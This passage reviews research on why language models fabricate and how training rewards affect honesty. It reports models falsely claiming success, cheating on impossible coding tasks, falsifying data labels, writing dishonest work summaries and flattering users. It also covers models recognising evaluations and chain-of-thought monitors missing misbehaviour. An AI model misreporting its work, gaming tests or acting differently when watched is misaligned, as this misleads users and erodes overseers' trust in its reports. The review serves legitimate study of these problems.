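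Suppose that in the earlier group of eight attempts, an admission now earns 1 and any claim of success earns 0. The average reward is still 0.25, but each of the two admissions has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the six false claims has an advantage of −0.25. This reward is grounded in the sense used here because the developer created the obstacle and knows that the task is impossible, so the grader doesn't have to judge whether a claim of success looks convincing.

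Rewarding a model for admitting failure is harder on ordinary tasks, because the developer often doesn't know whether the model could have succeeded. The reward could then encourage it to give up too early. OpenAI's tests for missing images and broken tools also closely resemble the training tasks. On the broader AbstentionBench, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with o3's 44%. This gain is much smaller than the fall from 87% to 9% on missing images, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

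OpenAI also checked a large sample of conversations representative of normal use. A monitoring model that read the chain of thought flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a separate validation set, about one in five of the monitor's flags was wrong, and it missed about one in six deceptive conversations. So the improvement extended beyond artificial tests, but false reports remained.

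New forms of misreporting can also appear as developers reduce the old ones. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a later OpenAI system card, lists among deceptive behaviors "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1. A reward designed around missing images wouldn't necessarily discourage that behavior.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic's models have also improved on tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems without a warning and 20.0% when told not to cheat. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%. Digital Applied (2026), in an article about Anthropic's June report, gives a measure closer to false reporting, which is how often models wrote dishonest summaries of their coding work. Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time, compared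 with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But the same June report describes failures in everyday use inside Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which discusses the report's account of 886 real sessions, Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A model that does well on tests of code summaries may therefore still report its work unreliably in longer, less predictable tasks.

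OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at their highest reasoning settings. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instruction against such behavior that its products normally include, so the rates should be lower in those products.

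OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool and had another model look for bad behavior. That model flagged low-severity problems, which include overstating confidence or success, in 19.5% of Sol's responses and still in 13.6% of Astra's. Deception, concealed uncertainty and reward hacking were among the categories that became less common.

Penalties for cheating may also change how models behave on tasks where developers didn't apply them. OpenAI penalised any cheating it noticed during Astra's training. After training, it gave Astra very difficult hacking challenges with a shortcut planted outside the permitted target. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the challenges legitimately. But Astra's training differed from Sol's in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much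 the penalties contributed.

### Do lower test scores mean fewer false reports?

A model may report its work more honestly during a test because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data about model welfare. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained how false data would harm welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But in some of the runs where it did falsify labels, it later repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

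At Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Apollo's samples included a mention that the model was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because the evaluation lasted only three days.

Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators who examined the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a particular choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema says Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether the behavior became better or worse. Without such an estimate, it is unclear how far the falling rates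 on tests apply to normal use.

Monitoring real conversations avoids some of this problem, but the method OpenAI used for o3 and GPT-5 has become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of misbehavior than that of earlier models. Without that evidence, a false report may look like an ordinary mistake.

Developers could look for this evidence in a model's activations instead, and OpenAI says it is investigating such methods. The probe that Bottman and Oblomkov used on logic puzzles still worked after the models had stopped answering honestly. But they knew the right answer to every puzzle, so they could train the probe and measure its accuracy. To build a probe for false reports, a developer needs examples of work that looks finished, with reliable labels for whether the model really did it. Those labels are easy to get when the developer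 has removed an image or disabled a tool, but much harder to get for a long software project in which all the tests pass.

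## Does the training method or the content of the reward matter?

Comparisons between finished models, such as o3 and GPT-5, can't show which part of their training changed how often they fabricate. A developer who moves from imitation to RLVR has the model train on its own text, checks that text against the truth, and chooses how much reward to give "I don't know". Any of these changes could reduce fabrication without the others.

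### Four kinds of training

The source of the text and the presence of a check give four combinations.

| | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Text by others | SFT | SFT on verified demonstrations |
| Text by the model | On-policy distillation | RLVR |

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and another model (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

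$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_S$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, as in DAgger, but nobody checks whether the teacher is right.

The three explanations of fabrication make different predictions for the four methods.

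| Training | If errors compound | If imitation teaches answers the model doesn't know | If scores reward guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More fabrication | More fabrication | Guessing continues |
| SFT on verified demonstrations | No better than SFT | No better, unless the model knows the facts | Guessing continues, unless examples include abstentions |
| On-policy distillation | Less fabrication | Depends on what the teacher knows | Guessing continues, unless the teacher abstains |
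| RLVR | Less fabrication, even with a poor check | Less fabrication, if abstaining can win | Depends on the reward for abstaining |

The views that models move their fabrication to untestable claims, or that they learn to fake success, are only about RLVR. If either view is right, RLVR should reduce false statements among the claims that the checker tests, but not elsewhere.

The teacher's knowledge matters even though the student writes the text. Suppose the teacher gives Anna Berg's true birthday a probability of 95%, gives "I don't know" 1%, and splits the remaining 4% evenly among the other 364 dates. If the student doesn't know the date and always abstains, its loss is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If it guesses evenly among all 365 dates, its loss is about 3.2, so training favors guessing. If the teacher instead abstains 90% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly, the student's loss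 is about 0.1 for abstaining and 2.3 for guessing, so training favors abstaining.

### True text that the model doesn't know

Training on verified demonstrations can increase fabrication. Wei and colleagues used correct reference answers for SFT, and the new facts in Gekhman's experiment were also correct, but in both cases models gave more wrong answers after learning them.

In an older experiment, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024, *FLAME*) found a similar effect in longer texts. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. About 55% of the model's claims were correct with documents and 39% without. They then trained the model on each kind of biography and tested it without documents.

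| Training of Llama 2 7B | Share of claims right (%) | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by a fact check | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

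Imitating the more accurate biographies made the model slightly less accurate than imitating its own biographies. The effect was much larger with DPO. When the training pairs favored the biographies written with documents, the model wrote about 13 more wrong claims per biography than before training, and fewer right ones. The algorithm was the same in both DPO runs, so it can't explain the difference between them. Lin and colleagues think the documents supplied facts the model didn't know, and that training on those facts encouraged it to state unfamiliar information. Nearly half the claims written with documents were still wrong, so this isn't a pure test of verified demonstrations.

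Demonstrations can work much better when they teach a rule that applies to new cases. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose synthetic failures in AI training runs. The 1,877 tasks covered only 30 basic types of failure. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on hard tasks from 0.31 to 0.79, while 15 steps of GRPO without demonstrations barely changed it. In the main experiment, 60 steps of GRPO after SFT added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of task (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51).

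Most of the errors that remained after SFT were the same in every attempt, which gave GRPO little to learn from and probably explains part of the small gain. The experiment measured the accuracy of diagnoses, not fabrication, and longer reinforcement learning might have achieved more. But it shows that imitation training is sometimes enough. A model can learn 30 types of failure from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

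### The model's own text, with and without a check

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of Llama 1 7B on answers the model had written itself. It wrote several answers to each biography or medical question. One version learned to imitate all of them. For the other, a program compared the claims in the answers with Wikipedia, and DPO trained the model to prefer answers with a larger share of supported claims.

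A third version used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those attempts that gave the most common answer. DPO then favored the answers whose claims had the higher average score. The table gives the average number of claims per answer.

| Training of Llama 1 7B | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
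|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own answers | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| DPO, ranked by its own consistency | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

Checking against Wikipedia removed more than two thirds of the wrong claims in biographies without losing right ones. Human raters judged 85% of the resulting model's biographical claims correct, compared with 58% after SFT. Ranking by consistency removed even more wrong claims, but it also removed about a quarter of the right ones and slightly increased medical errors. Consistency can expose a guessed birthday, because the model usually gives a different date each time, but not an error that the model has learned and always repeats.

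These results come from an early model, but later experiments fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues' document-based rewards reduced fabrication, while a reward for overall quality didn't do so reliably. In Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison lottery, models also trained on their own text but didn't stay honest, so that kind of training isn't enough by itself.

A signal from inside the model can partly replace an outside check during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web searches to judge claims by Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those judgments, then used probes to reward Gemma for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. The complete system made 58% fewer hallucinated claims than the original model. But only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model fabricating less in its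 first draft. The rest came from detecting and fixing claims while the model was in use, which the original model could also do to some extent with the same monitoring.

Training a model on its own text seems to help it keep what it already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated older skills. Reinforcement learning left those skills nearly unchanged, while SFT taught new skills at the expense of old ones. Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely, so the researchers tested a version that only reinforced right answers. This version also kept the model close to where it started.

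Here too, the training text matters more than the algorithm. SFT on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting when SFT used answers the model had written once at the start, and less when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data. These studies measured lost skills, not invented facts, but if new facts interfere with old ones, as in Gekhman's experiment, training a model on text it has recently written should prevent some of the damage.

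### Copying a teacher's certainty

On-policy distillation is the best test of the compounding-errors explanation. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a form of it in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher also sees a correct demonstration, so it can be confident of answers that the student has to work out or guess.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31.0% to 49.1% after this training. Its average stated confidence also rose, from 90% to 97%, although about half its answers were still wrong. On tool use, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. By then, the model stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer.

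In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, standard distillation made models more certain but narrowed the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the gap shrank from 59 to 48 percentage points because accuracy rose more than confidence. It also shrank in their other comparisons of standard distillation with the original models. These results don't support the paper's claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse, at least by this measure.

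To correct the confidence, the researchers had the student answer each question several times without help and checked the answers. If three of eight were right, the training text gave a confidence of 0.375 instead of the teacher's near-certainty. On science questions, the calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.27, while accuracy barely changed, at 50.0%.

They also compared reinforcement learning with a form of distillation in which the teacher sees feedback from a checker. Each method had a version that trained the model's stated confidence to match its results. The reinforcement learning version used the reward that Damani and colleagues designed.

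| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, science | Calibration error, science | Accuracy, tool use | Calibration error, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.17 | 65.7% | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward | 65.8% | 0.14 | 61.9% | 0.18 |
| Distillation with feedback | 80.6% | 0.16 | 66.2% | 0.30 |
| The same, with measured confidence | 80.3% | 0.14 | 70.9% | 0.13 |

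On tool use, switching from GRPO to distillation hardly changed the calibration error, while training for accurate confidence cut it sharply under both methods. On science questions, all the differences in calibration were small, but the calibration reward lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on their own training task. The training method may therefore affect how much accuracy a developer loses by training for calibration, but it affected calibration itself less than the training target did.

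Much less is known about how often distilled models invent facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to help small models commit only to claims they consider reliable. But the distillation follows supervised training for the same purpose, and the teacher demonstrates the caution that the student is meant to learn. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports finding no studies of whether on-policy distillation narrows the difference in calibration between teacher and student on long tasks.

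We lack counts of how often a model answers wrongly or abstains after distillation from teachers that know more than it does, and from teachers that know no more. None of the studies above trained one model in all four ways on the same factual questions. Few tests have compared verified demonstrations with unverified ones on the same subjects, so it is hard to say what verification adds to imitation.

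### Twelve pairs of models

Without such an experiment, researchers have compared models that others had trained. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested 12 reasoning models alongside counterparts that don't reason before answering. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without supplying any documents. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

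| Counterpart → reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RLVR | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | SFT, then RLVR | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | SFT, then RLVR | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RLVR | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RLVR only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
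| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | RLVR only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | RLVR only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distilled | SFT only | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | SFT only | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1 distilled | SFT only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1 distilled | SFT only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
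| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | SFT, then on-policy distillation | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with SFT and then RLVR did better on both tests. The largest gains were DeepSeek-R1's 4.7 points on SimpleQA and Qwen3-32B's 4.0 on TriviaQA. The three models trained with RLVR alone all did worse on TriviaQA, and MiMo lost 29.9 points. The other five learned from stronger models. Four of them only imitated text by DeepSeek-R1. Yao and colleagues also class the fifth, Qwen3-14B, as SFT only, but the Qwen3 technical report says that its developers followed the imitation with on-policy distillation. The average score over the two tests fell for all five, and it fell most for the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 16.0 points on TriviaQA.

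These figures measure accuracy, not fabrication rates. A model that abstains more can lose accuracy while fabricating less, as GPT-5-mini did compared with o4-mini. A model can also fail without making any claim. Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero sometimes repeated the same thoughts until it ran out of space. This happened in 14.7% of its wrong TriviaQA outputs, or almost 10% of all its outputs on that benchmark. Its accuracy had fallen by 20 points, so up to about half of that loss could come from this repetition instead of confident false answers.

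The calibration results come closer to measuring fabrication. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B. RLVR alone and distillation may therefore leave models too consistent in their wrong answers.

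Yao and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. They concluded that RLVR alone and SFT alone had erased some of this information, but their figures can't support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake. A probe that is right only 15.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question would also be evidence that the information is still there, because reversing its answers would make it right 84.5% of the time.

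The four successes don't isolate the effect of training either. The researchers compared Qwen3-32B with the same model with reasoning switched off, so training can't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B were substitutes for starting models that the researchers couldn't use. That leaves GLM-4-Z1-32B, which gained only 0.6 points on SimpleQA (about 26 questions) and 2.7 on TriviaQA. The data, developers and amount of training also differed between the groups. Yao and colleagues trained no models, and they call for experiments with stricter controls.

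### The opposite result

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary ones on three other tests and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers to 45.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

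Li and Ng's results directly contradict those of Yao and colleagues only on DeepSeek-R1, which did better than V3 on Yao's tests and worse on Li and Ng's. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own, and Yao and colleagues also found that distilled models usually did worse.

The tests also measure different things. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a wrong answer may repeat a human error instead of inventing a fact. HaluEval gives the model both candidate answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The distilled Qwen 7B model scored 11.6%, and missing knowledge can't explain a result that far below chance. The model must have systematically preferred the false answers or often failed to give a usable verdict. In the same results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all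 three tests, so reasoning models don't always do worse.

Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why a reward for the final answer alone might cause hallucination. The first is noise. If a model is right with probability *p*, most attempts earn nothing and a few produce a large update. In a simple version of the algorithm, the standard deviation of the update relative to its average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

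This is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in 100 attempts. Second, a model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and many unlikely answers are false. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so training never corrects it.

The third argument is sound, and it also holds for GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. But it explains why training leaves a confident error in place, not why training would create one. The second argument could explain new errors, but it assumes that the model keeps its answers varied. Hu and colleagues describe several studies in which reinforcement learning made answers less varied. Unlike the scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues, none of the three includes the option to abstain.

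Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, checks the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Another model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. If the answer is right and the reasoning has five sentences, three supported, one neutral and one contradicted, the reward is 1 + 2/5, or 1.4.

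FSPO also changes which parts of an answer training reinforces. If an answer has an advantage of +0.5, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −0.5 instead. If the answer has an advantage of −0.5, the tokens of a supported sentence get +0.5, so a correct step can become more likely even when the final answer is wrong.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. Its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a reward for the final answer alone, which did clearly worse than FSPO on HaluEval and on a maths test. This is better evidence than their six pairs because both runs used the same starting model, the same data and the model's own text, so the content of the reward made the difference. However, the test didn't count abstentions.

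*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) develops this idea for small reasoning models and compares its method with SFT, ordinary GRPO and FSPO. The method checks every step, but training Qwen3-1.7B with it took 29 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for GRPO, because the model learned to write much shorter reasoning.

### What 58 sources leave open

Li and Ng's title describes a dilemma in which better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. Yu and colleagues searched the literature for a controlled demonstration of this. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability that a training method causes, and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability. A comparison meets their criterion if

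$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

The two margins, δ, are the smallest changes that matter, and the researchers have to choose them beforehand. Both versions of the model must start from the same base, differ only in the method under test, and be tested with the same questions and judge. The plausible range for each change must also exclude changes smaller than its margin. Suppose the margins are 2 points for reasoning and 1 point for facts, and a method raises maths accuracy by 10 points but lowers factual accuracy by 4. If the plausible range for the factual change is −7 to −0.5, the comparison fails because the true loss might be smaller than 1 point.

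None of the 58 sources they reviewed met the criterion. None would have met it even without the requirements for margins and statistical certainty.

This doesn't show that training for reasoning is harmless. A poorly controlled study fails the test even if the harm it reports is real, and Yu and colleagues say the question remains open. The test also excludes some strong evidence. Even a careful study fails if it covers only factual questions, because it has no separate measure of reasoning, and a method that makes both reasoning and factual reliability worse fails too. Because the test covers only harm, its negative result is not evidence that grounded rewards help.

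### An experiment that would decide it

Yu and colleagues also describe the experiment they consider missing. Researchers would randomly assign copies of one starting model to different rewards. They would keep the data, training budget, algorithm and evaluation the same, and do several runs for each reward with different random seeds. They would then count wrong answers, useful answers and needless abstentions separately on the same questions.

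Wei and colleagues have already done part of this by giving the same starting models different rewards for abstaining. To test the training method as well, the experiment would need five versions of the model:

- The first imitates correct answers by others.
- The second trains on its own text with random rewards.
- The third earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
- The fourth earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.
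- The fifth imitates others' answers, but with "I don't know" in place of those the starting model can't give.

The model trains on its own text with both the random reward and the reward for right answers, so comparing them would show what the check adds. Comparing the two checked rewards would isolate the value of abstaining. The fourth and fifth versions both learn from tests of what the model knows, so comparing them would show how much reinforcement learning adds to well-labelled imitation. Further copies could use on-policy distillation, with one teacher that knows more than the student and one that doesn't.

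The definition of a needless abstention shouldn't depend on the trained model's own caution. The researchers could require every version to answer all the questions in a separate test, as Chen and colleagues did. An abstention would count as needless if the model usually gets that question right in the separate test. The test would also distinguish a model that has stopped answering questions it could get right from one that has lost knowledge.

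Matching the amount of training is harder because GRPO may write eight or more answers to each question, while SFT uses one that already exists. The two methods therefore can't use both the same number of questions and the same amount of computation. One solution is to run the supervised versions twice, once with the same questions as GRPO and once with enough extra examples to match its computation.

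The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. If results typically vary by 3 percentage points between seeds, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 16 runs for each reward. Yao's successful models gained between 0.6 and 4.7 points, so confirming differences of that size would take many runs. But in Wei's experiment without documents, Llama's rate of wrong answers differed by 43 points between the two rewards, and a few runs of each would be enough to confirm an effect that large.

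If training on the model's own text is what reduces wrong answers, they should fall even with random rewards. If the check is what matters, they should fall with both checked rewards. If the reward for abstaining is what matters, they should fall most in the fourth and fifth versions, even though one is trained by reinforcement and the other by imitation.

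## Does honesty learned on checkable questions carry over?

Even if researchers ran that experiment, they could count fabrications only on questions with reference answers, and many questions people ask chatbots have none. A model trained on checkable questions may learn a general habit of stating only what it has grounds for, in which case grounded rewards would reduce fabrication on other questions too. Or it may learn which kinds of claims a checker examines and be careful only about those.

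Small experiments show some carry-over. When Song and colleagues mixed unanswerable maths problems into training, larger models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence, but it was far less well calibrated on other tasks than on its training task. Commercial developers train on a far wider range of tasks, so their models might show more carry-over.

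### How often deployed models guess

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on public facts. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives PersonQA results for these two reasoning models and the earlier o1. The table shows percentages, and the last two columns are based on the assumption that the first two are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
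|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75 |

o3 knew more than o1 but also guessed more. Out of 100 questions it attempted 29 more, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Accuracy ranks o3 first, but if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, o1 comes first with 31 points against 26. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and wrote that it would take more research to explain the results.

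Rewards that don't penalise wrong answers would have this effect, but OpenAI doesn't describe the rewards in the card. OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning too, so the figures don't compare reinforcement learning with imitation.

On some tests, later models rarely fabricate. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, even without web access. With reasoning and web search, GPT-5 got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. But a model that can look up an answer doesn't need to judge whether it already knows it, so results with and without search measure different things.

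Results on other tests are much worse. AA-Omniscience, by the company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, as the last column of the table does. The newsletter post *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* by karozieminski reports spring 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's 86% rate measures how readily it guesses when it doesn't know, not the share of its answers that were false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 9 and declines 1 has a rate of 90%. A model that gets 50 right, guesses wrongly on 15 and declines 35 has a rate of only 30%, although it made more false statements. Kalai and colleagues' published SimpleQA results imply rates of 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. The questions differ too much to rank GPT-5.5 against these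 models, but the figures show no steady decline in guessing from one release to the next.

OpenAI could check GPT-6 Astra's reports on its coding work, so the fact that they were more honest doesn't show what the newest models do when nobody can check.

### Real papers cited for the wrong claims

*HalluHard* tests claims that take more effort to check. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model is told to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside coding, a judge model picks out individual claims and searches for the cited source, reading the full text where it can. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it.

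Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, failing on 30.2% of this test on average, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately, as percentages.

| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
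| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed about four fifths of both models' faulty references, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's unsupported content and 65% of Claude's. A reader can check that a paper exists from its title, but has to read the paper to check whether it supports a claim. So the remaining errors are mostly the ones that are harder to check.

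Training can't explain the effect of search, because each model was the same with and without it, even though the pattern looks like the result of training against an easy check. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text, often in PDFs the models couldn't open. The models may have lacked access to what they were citing.

The 30% figure also counts true claims attached to the wrong source as failures, so it isn't a rate of false statements. The demand for citations may have increased fabrication too, as it did in Naboulsi's experiment. Search didn't always help. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

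In a second experiment in the same paper, which bears more directly on carry-over, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right.

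Another possible reason is that training examples about invented items are easier to make than examples about obscure ones. A developer can make up items and reward a model for saying they don't exist, much as OpenAI did with missing images. To reward a model for declining questions about obscure items, the developer first has to find out which ones that model doesn't know. A model trained mostly on invented items could learn to recognise them without learning to judge its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

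### Which faults have faded

If models learn honesty only on questions that can be checked, checkable faults should fade in newer models and uncheckable ones should remain. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, provide data for a rough test. They repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding, estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of that period, and called the finding expired if a fifth or less remained. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

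Invented references are among the expired findings. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. A fifth of the original rate would still be 11%, but Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the detailed results as showing rates at or near zero for the best models.

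*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. This is consistent with Queen and Zou's more encouraging results, because authors in 2025 used earlier models, and often not the best ones.

In the Stanford study, six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, and models no longer tended to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. However, they had become more likely to match their praise to the user's stated preference. Vladimir Gubailovsky's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026) summed up the study in its headline as models no longer inventing references but flattering users more and more. The claim about flattery is too broad, because only this kind of praise had increased.

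That contrast fits the view that faults fade when they can be checked. A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure can be caught with a reference answer, but there is no reference answer for how much praise a user's essay deserves. Anthropic's data on its own model also fit this view. It found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage from its report on personal guidance quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, and a program can check very little in either.

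The other faults on the list fit this pattern less well. A program can look up whether a software package exists, yet the tendency to invent package names had only weakened. A simple count shows whether a model's random numbers are evenly spread, yet uneven random numbers had become more common. Models had also stopped preferring research abstracts written by AI, although no checker can settle which abstract is better. A fault may fade only if developers actually put a check for it into training, but they rarely publish their rewards, so outsiders can't test this explanation on the list.

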